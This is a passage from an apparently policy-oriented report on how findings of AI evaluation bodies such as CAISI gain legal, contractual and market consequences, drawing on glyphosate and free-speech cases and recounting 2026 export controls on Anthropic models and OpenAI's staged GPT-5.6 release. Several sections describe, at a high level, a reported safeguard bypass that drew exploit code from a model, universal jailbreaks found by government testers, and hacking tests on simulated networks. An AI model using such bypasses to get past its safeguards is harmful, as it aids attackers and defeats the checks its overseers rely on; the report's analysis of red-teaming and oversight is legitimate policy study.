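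The Texas provision also covers NIST's later revisions of the profile, because it refers to the "most recent version". By contrast, the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) imposes a duty. Organisations that let AI control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk policy and consider the latest version of NIST's framework when they do.

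Federal officials may also disrupt this route. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) describes a task force, created under a December 2025 executive order, that challenges state AI laws the administration considers too burdensome. If a court struck down the whole Texas law, the ruling would remove both the NIST defence and the liability that makes the defence useful to companies.

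### What the government buys

Government buyers can make a guide binding on companies by writing it into their contracts. NIST's Special Publication 800-171, for example, sets out how organisations outside the federal government should protect sensitive but unclassified federal information on their computers. NIST cannot make defence contractors follow it, but Defense Department contracts required them to do so by the end of 2017. The department has since built a certification programme to check compliance, which PolicyRisk (2026) lists among the mandates related to NIST's work.

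A contractor that breaks its promise can face a financial penalty as well as lose the contract. In March 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had misled the government about its security. It had given itself a score of 104, out of a maximum of 110, for following NIST's SP 800-171. An outside consultant later put the score at minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct the figure it had given the government. The penalty came from a law against defrauding the government, but the company's failure was measured against NIST's requirements.

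When a guide becomes binding through government contracts, the buyer has more control over its effect than the guide's author does. In May 2024, shortly before NIST published the third revision of SP 800-171, the Defense Department told contractors to keep following the second revision. It could also waive a requirement for a supplier it badly needed. A company can avoid the requirements by no longer selling to the government, which is easy for a firm with many private customers and almost impossible for one that makes missile parts.

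CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration could give model test results similar consequences. If federal buyers began to require a particular score, private buyers might copy the requirement to avoid writing their own. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says California's AI certification framework could likewise shape what other customers expect, even though it applies only to companies selling to the state.

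### Agencies with powers of their own

A finding can give an agency a reason to punish a company when the agency already has the power to do so. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Congress did not write the Cybersecurity Framework into that ban, but the FTC and several financial regulators used it to judge whether companies they were investigating had protected data adequately, according to Dark Reading's *5 Years of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework*, which called the result "pseudo-law".

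CAISI's report on Heron might go to the FTC, a bank regulator or the export-control office in CAISI's own department. Officials there would decide whether the finding justified an investigation or an order. The government's use of export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how severe such an order can be. The testers might not know that officials were considering an order, and they might have chosen a different test if they had known.

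Two things can stop another agency from acting on a CAISI finding. CAISI's agreement with the developer can restrict which agencies see the results and what they may do with them. The agency's own statute may also require more evidence than a test score, or entitle the developer to a hearing. Neither helps much if the agency can act quickly on national security grounds and explain its decision later.

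The draft Great American AI Act would create a formal route from assessment to enforcement. Private auditors would examine large developers twice a year and send their reports to CAISI's director. The Cato Institute notes that the US attorney general and state attorneys general could request copies, and that auditors could report suspected violations to them. Developers would at least know in advance where the reports might go, which they cannot know when officials decide this as they go along.

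### Reasonable care, in court and in insurance

Suppose criminals use Heron to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues Heron's maker for negligence. The hospital would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. There may be no statute that defines reasonable care for an AI model, so the hospital's lawyers would look for another document that does. CAISI's guidance might recommend stronger safeguards for models that can take over networks, and the agency's test report would show that the company knew Heron was one of them. A jury could then award damages even though the company had broken no rule.

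A court can find a company careless even if its rivals acted the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboats had them, but the court decided that a whole industry could be careless. Voluntary guidance makes it easier to argue that an industry was careless, because it shows that experts had already recommended the precaution.

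Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary programme in which developers can give the government early access to *covered frontier models*, those whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set through a classified process. In its advice on the order, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary programmes with many participants tend to become standards of care. That is a prediction about future cases, and a jury might struggle to apply a standard whose threshold is secret. The prediction is more plausible for published guidance that most of the industry follows.

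Insurers can act much earlier than courts. An insurer that covers Heron's maker against lawsuits might read CAISI's report and raise the premium, demand better safeguards or refuse to cover damage from hacking. It doesn't need proof that the finding is right if it suspects that a jury might believe it. Heron's maker can look for another insurer, but others will probably have read the same report.

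A legislature can weaken this route by keeping reports out of damages suits, as Congress did for accident reports by the National Transportation Safety Board. It can also make following the guidance a defence, as Ohio did for data breaches. A defence gives companies a reason to follow the guidance, and possibly to lobby for easier guidance.

### Customers and investors

A published test result can have consequences without any official acting on it. If CAISI publishes a poor score for Heron and journalists report it, a bank that had planned to use Heron may pick another model. Investors may sell their shares in Heron's developer before any customer has left. The company cannot appeal against a bank's decision not to buy its product, so its only remedy is to persuade people that the finding is wrong or matters less than they think.

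A good finding can help the company just as much. Readers usually see a simpler result than the one the testers produced. A headline might say "Heron can take over computer networks" and omit that the test involved 20 attempts on an undefended practice network with the safeguards switched off. Testers can put the conditions next to the score and show how rival models did, but they cannot make anyone read them. This matters most when CAISI publishes comparisons, as it has for Chinese models, because a buyer can act on a ranking without understanding the test.

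### Glyphosate: one finding and a decade of consequences

Glyphosate is a weedkiller and was for decades the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup. In March 2015, 17 experts met at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, and classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". They found limited evidence from studies of people, mainly of a possible link to a blood cancer called non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and stronger evidence from animal studies. IARC cannot ban a chemical or require a warning, and its published rules leave such decisions to governments.

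The classification identified a *hazard*, meaning that a substance can cause harm under some circumstances, but did not estimate the *risk*, which is how likely harm is at the doses people encounter. IARC has put red meat in the same category as glyphosate, although this does not mean that the two are equally dangerous. Even with a good estimate of the risk, a government deciding what to do would still have to consider what farmers would use instead, how much a ban would cost and whether a warning or protective clothing would be enough.

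The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had concluded repeatedly since 1991 that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. The EPA and IARC disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. But IARC also relied on published research, while the EPA included unpublished studies submitted by companies, and the two interpreted some of the same evidence differently. Separating hazard assessment from decisions would therefore not have ended the scientific dispute.

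In 1986, California voters passed Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer. The law refers to another statute that relies on IARC's classifications, so state officials had to list glyphosate whatever they thought of the evidence, and they did so in July 2017. Monsanto argued that California had unlawfully handed its lawmaking power to a foreign body, but a state appeals court rejected that argument in 2018.

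Glyphosate stayed on California's list, but the listing's main effect, compulsory warnings, never came into force. A federal judge blocked the requirement in February 2018, before it took effect, and an appeals court upheld a permanent block in 2023 on free speech grounds. The appeals court held that California could not force companies to tell customers that glyphosate was known to cause cancer when most regulators disagreed.

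Lawsuits did far more damage to Monsanto. According to the ABA Journal, IARC's finding led more than 100,000 people with cancer, or their families, to sue the company for failing to warn them about Roundup. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, has spent about $11 billion on settlements. It also removed glyphosate from the Roundup it sells to American households, and said it did so to limit lawsuits and not because of any safety concern. Some countries banned glyphosate after IARC's report.

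John Durnell, one of the people who sued, had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. Monsanto argued that federal pesticide law barred the claim because it forbids states to require labels "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. One federal appeals court had accepted this argument and two others had rejected it, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure-to-Warn Claims* (2026).

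On 25 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that the EPA had approved a label without a cancer warning, and that Monsanto could not lawfully change it without the agency's permission (Hjelmaas, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). In the majority's view, a state jury that punished Monsanto for using that label was imposing a requirement different from the federal one. The two dissenting justices replied that the real federal requirement was the general ban on misleading or inadequate labels, and that Missouri's law required nothing more.

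The dissenters also relied on a provision that registering a pesticide "shall not be construed" as a defence to an offence under the federal law. The majority decided that the provision only stopped companies from using registration to block EPA enforcement, and so did not affect suits like Durnell's.

Hjelmaas concludes that the ruling closes off the main argument in thousands of Roundup cases. Claims that do not depend on the label, such as defective design, may survive. The Court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. Its ruling came 11 years after IARC's classification, when Bayer had already paid most of the money.

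Heron's maker could not count on similar protection. The EPA's approval protected Monsanto because Congress had set up a licensing system for pesticides and barred states from adding to it. No federal agency approves AI models this way, so a favourable CAISI report would be evidence in court but would not block the suit. The draft Great American AI Act would override some state laws on AI development, but the Cato Institute notes that it would not affect ordinary claims for damages.

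Heron's score resembles IARC's classification because it identifies a hazard. The risk depends on how often criminals would get past the safeguards, and how often they would then succeed against a real company. CAISI could reduce confusion by reporting the hazard and the risk separately, but it often lacks the data to estimate the risk. If the hazard is serious, delaying the report until that data is available would be a mistake, because officials need to know what to investigate.

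### Cooperation under an implied threat

The last route can work before any finding exists. An official asks the developer to submit Heron for testing, and the developer agrees because it fears the consequences of refusing. The official may never mention a penalty, but a company that depends on export licences and government contracts can infer that refusing would be unwise. Ropes & Gray expects companies that stay out of the new federal programme to face informal pressure, especially once their competitors have joined.

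The US Constitution limits such pressure when officials use it to suppress speech. The leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a commission that Rhode Island had created to protect young people from indecent books. The commission had no power to ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped taking orders for the books and collected unsold copies from shops.

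The Supreme Court held that Rhode Island was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. It rejected the commission's argument that it had only given advice, because the distributor had good reason to see the notices as threats. An evaluation body's threat can therefore be unlawful even if someone else would have to carry it out.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to a powerful regulator, Maria Vullo, who was New York's superintendent of financial services. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that she had told the insurer Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She had also sent letters urging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risks of such business. The Court ruled unanimously that the allegations, if true, described a violation of the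 NRA's freedom of speech.

Officials may still criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it. The Court distinguished persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's tone and wording, what power the official had, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned harmful consequences. No single factor is decisive, so a mild letter from an official who can revoke a licence may be more coercive than an angry one from an official without that power.

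Most requests to test Heron would be lawful under these cases. A CAISI employee who asks for early access and mentions that two rivals have agreed is using persuasion. If a senior Commerce official adds that the company's export licences will be processed faster once CAISI receives Heron, the request starts to look like coercion. But *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and a test of hacking skill does not obviously restrict speech. The company would have to show that the official was trying to punish or control expression, or find another legal argument.

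That would be easier if the official wanted to change Heron's answers about politics, and easier still if the company had criticised the government and an official then used CAISI's report to pressure cloud providers into dropping Heron. The second case is close to what the NRA alleged, because the official would be using one business to punish another for its views.

Courts have not settled how far AI models count as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But in 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A developer who resisted testing on free-speech grounds would be taking a considerable risk.

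Winning may not bring much relief either. After the Supreme Court's ruling, an appeals court decided in 2025 that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A developer would also need evidence of a threat that officials may have made only in conversation, and it would be suing a government whose goodwill it needs for its next model. The constitutional limit is therefore likely to deter only fairly blatant threats.

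### Who chose the consequence

"Consequence" covers both decisions elected legislators made openly and results nobody planned. The table sorts this section's examples by who attached the penalty, duty or benefit to the evaluator's work, and on what authority.

| Consequence | Who made the connection | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| California lists glyphosate | Voters, in 1986 | A law that relies on IARC's classifications |
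| Texas protects some companies that follow NIST's guidance | State legislature | A statute that names the guidance |
| Federal agencies must use the Cybersecurity Framework | The president | Control over federal agencies |
| Defence contractors must follow SP 800-171 | Defense Department | Contract terms |
| The FTC judges companies by the Cybersecurity Framework | FTC officials | A general ban on unfair and deceptive practices |
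| Monsanto pays to settle Roundup claims | People who sued, and the company | General state law on product warnings |
| Customers avoid a product | The customers | None needed |

Voters and legislators alone chose the consequences in California and Texas. Their choices were not necessarily wise, and the Californians who voted in 1986 could not have known what IARC would later decide about glyphosate. But people who write a consequence into law have a reason to think about its limits. California does not require a warning when exposure to a listed chemical is low enough, and Texas gives companies 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. An official or customer who reacts to a finding does not have to offer a similar exemption or time to fix the problem.

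The hardest cases arise when a legislature created the power but never considered this use of it. Congress authorised the FTC to act against unfair practices long before NIST wrote about cybersecurity, and an agency can reasonably consult the best available guide when applying a broad law. The justification is weaker if the agency uses a power meant for one problem to solve a different one, or treats a test score as proof of something the testers did not measure. The FTC must at least show that a company's conduct was unfair or deceptive. An official who uses a broad national security power may have to show much less, so a single disputed finding can matter much more.

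## The American release restrictions of 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, a national security power, to restrict two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew both from all its customers. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model to a short list of customers because the White House had asked it to. CAISI tested models from both companies, but more senior officials decided what to demand of the companies.

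### From Mythos to the executive order

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the progressive Center for American Progress, traces these events to April. Anthropic announced Mythos that month but released it only partially. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company warned of the danger to the public.

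Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worried about attacks on banks, was among the first officials to raise the alarm, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). He persuaded the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to reopen contact with Anthropic. Relations were bad because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February. Officials then argued for weeks about how strict a testing programme should be and whether to make it compulsory. President Trump signed the result, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

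### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, deals with the release of powerful models. It gave the secretaries of the Treasury, of War (working through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and of Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) 60 days to set up a testing scheme. They had to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

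The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, sets the threshold for a covered frontier model based on classified tests of hacking ability. The director must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, but need not consult anyone from the Commerce Department or NIST, the civilian agency that specialises in measurement. Developers see the assessments only "as appropriate".

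The three cabinet members also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public might wait longer, because the 30 days come before a limited release. The order does not set a minimum testing period, a pass mark or a consequence for a bad result.

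Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The disclaimer only stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for such a requirement, so it is narrower than a ban on licensing. Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws already give agencies, and provides that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company facing a licensing demand under another law could not defeat it by citing the disclaimer.

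The disclaimer also gave up little power that the president had. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without an existing statute, which the order did not rely on, or a new one from Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, pointed out that the section containing the disclaimer still creates much of what a compulsory system would need, above all a government test for when a model has become dangerous.

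### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was intended for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Because the underlying model was the same, only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the hacking capabilities available in Mythos.

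On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that it was possible to get around them. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to a person familiar with its discussions. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), published in Politico, reconstructs what followed. On Friday morning, Bessent, Wiles and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, met with other senior officials. A White House official said they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt that they had "proof".

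Officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged the company to pull the model voluntarily. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and much less serious than one that would disable the safeguards altogether. Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded. A person close to Anthropic said officials had first asked for Amodei around noon. The directive arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

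Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the "is informed" letter, which came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau uses these letters to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the legal basis was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

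Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the rule covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, as it explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

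### How serious was the bypass?

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed the concern rested on Amazon's report, in which researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases by leading developers.

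Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its argument about the harm from this particular bypass is strong. The argument is weaker on whether the safeguards were as secure as the company had promised, which seems to have been what worried officials. A method that extracts a harmless answer may be the first step towards extracting a dangerous one. According to Fortune (2026), officials maintained that the bypass did unlock dangerous capabilities. They did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge this claim.

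The controls may also have had a second motive. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials were concerned about a China-linked group's suspected access to Mythos. That would explain why the government restricted foreigners, even though an American criminal could exploit the weakness just as easily. But it was unclear how the group had gained access or how the White House had learned of it.

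### How Anthropic got its models back

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote in a letter described by Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". On 30 June, he told the company that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, ending what Cyber Security News (*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026) called an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

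In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic also promised to give government partners more early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would assign technical staff to work beside the government's evaluators, provide computing power for their tests and tell officials quickly about significant bypasses. These commitments are formally voluntary. But Lutnick lifted the restrictions after the company had agreed to address security risks proactively, DW reported,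 citing a letter seen by Reuters, so the company had little bargaining power.

### GPT-5.6 and the list of approved customers

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration since before Anthropic's withdrawal (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked OpenAI to limit the launch. On 24 June, Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

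On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. No agency had ordered it to limit the release. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said that it was acting at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". It objected that the process kept the best tools from users who needed them, including people defending computer networks.

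Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers before they got access, although OpenAI described the process as sending names and getting feedback. The Next Web (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials approved access customer by customer. The feedback was in effect permission if OpenAI would have dropped any name officials disliked.

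More testing and meetings followed. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wide release, which took place the next day. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also said it had received a green light. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, during which OpenAI made many changes.

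The published evidence makes it hard to see a common standard behind the two cases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks (bypasses that work for many kinds of harmful request) for hacking tasks in every round of its tests, often developing one within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find more. Anthropic, by contrast, knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when the government restricted it.

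This does not prove that officials favoured OpenAI. The British testers could see parts of the safeguards that real attackers cannot, and GPT-5.6 seemed slightly less capable than Mythos 5. Officials may also have had classified results. However, a developer who studied both cases would have learned little about what the government required.

The order's framework was due in August. The administration reportedly finished it early that month but did not publish it, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

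### Is this licensing?

A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it acts and penalises it for acting without permission. Anthropic was in this position from 12 to 30 June, when it needed a government licence before any foreigner could use its new models. Americans also lost access, although no law required this.

It is less clear whether OpenAI was in the same position. Conner argues that it was, because the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI's statements offer some support for this. It openly disliked the way it launched the model but called it "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it expected that refusing would delay the wide release. But OpenAI was already cooperating before Anthropic's troubles began, and it might have accepted a short delay anyway, to keep officials' goodwill or because it shared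 some of their concerns.

When President Trump signed the order, his former AI adviser Dean Ball argued that it would lead to involuntary licensing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, Ball wrote that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. An ordinary licensing office publishes its criteria and hears appeals, so a company can prepare for a decision and challenge a bad one. By this argument, the disclaimer in section 3 may have left developers with the burdens of licensing but not its protections.

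Conner also worries that a president could abuse this power, for example by secretly giving one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other, or by holding back a model that competes with one in which the president's family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner objects to one person exercising this power in secret, without explicit authority from Congress. The point about Congress fits the informal arrangement with OpenAI better than the directive to Anthropic, which cited a statute.

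Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) describes a related argument about the directive by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. He argues that the government has enormous power to treat AI models as national security assets, but that no coherent legal framework governs when it should use that power or what it has to show first.

The administration rejects the comparison with licensing. Its officials say testing is voluntary and point to the disclaimer. They also say the danger was real. A source told Axios that the government intervened over GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, not because it wanted tighter control in general. In accounts that Fortune (2026) collected, senior officials described the controls on Anthropic as a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and frequent critic of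 Anthropic, denied that the controls were linked to the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

The government lifted the controls quickly once Anthropic had blocked the technique, which is some evidence that its concern was sincere. But sincerity does not settle the dispute, since governments usually create licences because they are worried about a real danger. The administration is right that no law required OpenAI to limit its launch, but its broader claim that companies alone make release decisions cannot be true of Anthropic's case two weeks earlier.

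### What CAISI did

CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the withdrawal, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. But Transformer called CAISI "only peripherally involved" in the export controls and in the delay and approval of GPT-5.6. In its account, the outcome depended on a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. It gives Lutnick a smaller role than Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), which put him first among the officials running AI policy. Neither account suggests that CAISI's testers drove the decision.

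CAISI was more active once the controls were in force. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic from the following Monday, and CAISI tested the safeguards. CAISI also ran the additional tests of GPT-5.6 before the wide release, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The table compares CAISI's role at each stage with that of the decision-makers.

| Stage | Who decided or acted | CAISI's reported part |
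|---|---|---|
| Threshold for covered frontier models | The order gives this to the NSA director | None in the order |
| Warning about Fable 5 | Amazon, with a check by the NSA | None reported |
| Export controls, 12 June | Commerce Secretary, after White House talks | Earlier testing, with little apparent influence |
| Controls lifted, 26 and 30 June | Commerce Secretary | Technical meetings and tests of the safeguards |
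| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices | None reported |
| Wide release of GPT-5.6, 9 July | OpenAI, after talks with senior officials | Additional testing |

Most of CAISI's findings are not public. The contents list of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card includes a section on a CAISI evaluation of the model's hacking skill, but the later GPT-5.6 card has no such section. Its absence does not mean that CAISI found nothing, especially as the administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments in June.

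The evidence available included the British institute's tests, in which GPT-5.6's most capable version took over a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute judged that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once it was inside them, but warned that real networks are larger and more complex than the simulated one.

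### Did the evaluator become a regulator?

The June restrictions came about when a private company supplied a finding, an intelligence agency checked it, and a cabinet secretary acted on it under an old power. Mission creep at CAISI therefore does not explain them. Even if CAISI had only published research on test methods, Amazon could still have called the White House and Lutnick could still have signed the letter. The controls also took effect before the order's testing scheme existed, so they were not the result of a model crossing the NSA's threshold.

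The restrictions expanded the use of export law. Congress wrote that law to control what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, but here it stopped Americans from using an American product. Keeping CAISI separate from the Bureau of Industry and Security could not prevent this. Both belong to the Commerce Department, so Lutnick could rely on CAISI's findings, ignore them or act on someone else's.

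The evidence from July is more mixed. If officials wanted CAISI to finish its tests before they would support a wide release of GPT-5.6, then its work had become a step in an approval process, even though its staff were only running tests. That would not show that the tests influenced the decision. CAISI's influence might grow, since Transformer reported that it would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing.

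Internal records could show which explanation is right, especially the memos that Lutnick saw before signing the June directive. If the memos included a recommendation from CAISI to restrict Fable 5, its staff had gone beyond assessment. If they contained only Amazon's report and the NSA's view, CAISI played no part in the decision. The wording of CAISI's own reports also matters. Telling Lutnick that Heron had taken over a practice network in 12 of 20 attempts would be assessment, while advising him that Heron was safe to release would be part of a licensing decision.

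Disagreements between CAISI and senior officials would be especially informative, because when they agree, it is unclear who followed whom. Anthropic's account suggests there may have been one. If CAISI told officials before 12 June that Fable's original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, and they restricted the model anyway, CAISI had very little power over the outcome. But Anthropic did not say when CAISI reached that view, and CAISI's researchers may have reached it only during the repairs.

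The best evidence of CAISI's role in July would be the conditions for ending each restriction. If GPT-5.6 had to pass a CAISI test, the testers had an effective veto, whoever announced the decision, whereas if officials only wanted to hear the results, CAISI remained an adviser. OpenAI's decision to keep experts in Washington does not help show which role CAISI had, since a company might do this either because it feared a gatekeeper or because it valued a tester's advice.

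## Drift towards promotion and political direction

An evaluation body can lose its neutrality without gaining any power over companies. It may start to argue for the industry it tests, or to give the government of the day the findings it wants. This is also mission creep, but it makes readers believe the body less, whereas a drift towards enforcement makes companies share less information with it.

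Suppose CAISI compares Heron with a foreign rival called Egret and reports that Heron is safer. A neutral tester might report this 90% of the time when Heron is safer and 10% of the time when it is not. A reader who began with no opinion should put the odds at 9 to 1 that Heron is safer. A tester who wants Heron to win might report it 95% of the time when Heron is safer and 60% of the time when it is not. The same report from this tester justifies odds of only about 3 to 2, so a foreign hospital choosing between the two models learns little from it.

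On these invented figures, if the partisan tester reports that Egret is safer, the odds become 8 to 1 in Egret's favour, because a tester who wanted Heron to win would rarely report that by mistake. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from a biased body's findings that go against its bias.

Political direction has a similar effect. If the president has quarrelled with Heron's maker, outsiders cannot tell whether a bad score reflects the model or the quarrel. The officials who need to know whether Heron is dangerous cannot tell either.

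### The missions of 2023 and 2025

The table compares the work the Commerce Department described when it announced the AI Safety Institute in 2023 with the work it described when it turned the institute into CAISI in 2025.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | CAISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall role | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI |
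| Risks | Emerging risks and known impacts | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Standards | Safety, security and testing of models; authentication of AI-generated content | Voluntary standards at home; US dominance of international standards |
| Foreign AI systems | No specific task | Assess adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign systems and international competition |
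| Foreign regulation | No specific task | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

The current mission statement, which NIST publishes under the body's newest name, differs from the 2025 version mainly in replacing "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence".

Some saw continuity in the 2025 change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson pointed to CAISI's focus on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation, and CAISI did continue testing. The administration thought the old institute had been the political one. In the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

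Two parts of CAISI's 2025 mission go beyond measurement. If European officials proposed making developers test models for hacking skill before selling them, and the rule seemed burdensome, CAISI's mission would require it to oppose the rule. But Heron's 12 successes in 20 attempts would be good evidence for the rule, so CAISI's advocates would have reason to wish its testers had not published the score.

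The aim of dominating international standards creates a similar conflict. If a Japanese test predicted real break-ins better than CAISI's own, a measurement scientist should recommend it, but an official who had to secure American dominance would have a reason not to. Governments routinely promote their own industries' proposals in standards meetings, but they can give that work to trade officials. An evaluator that promotes those proposals may even defeat its own purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that the US cannot credibly lead on standards without trusted methods of evaluation.

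Assessing international competition is harder to classify. How far Chinese models are behind is a factual question, and CAISI's published reports on those models are the best available evidence of how well the agency has answered it.

### DeepSeek and the commerce secretary

CAISI published its first major comparison in September 2025, after President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks).

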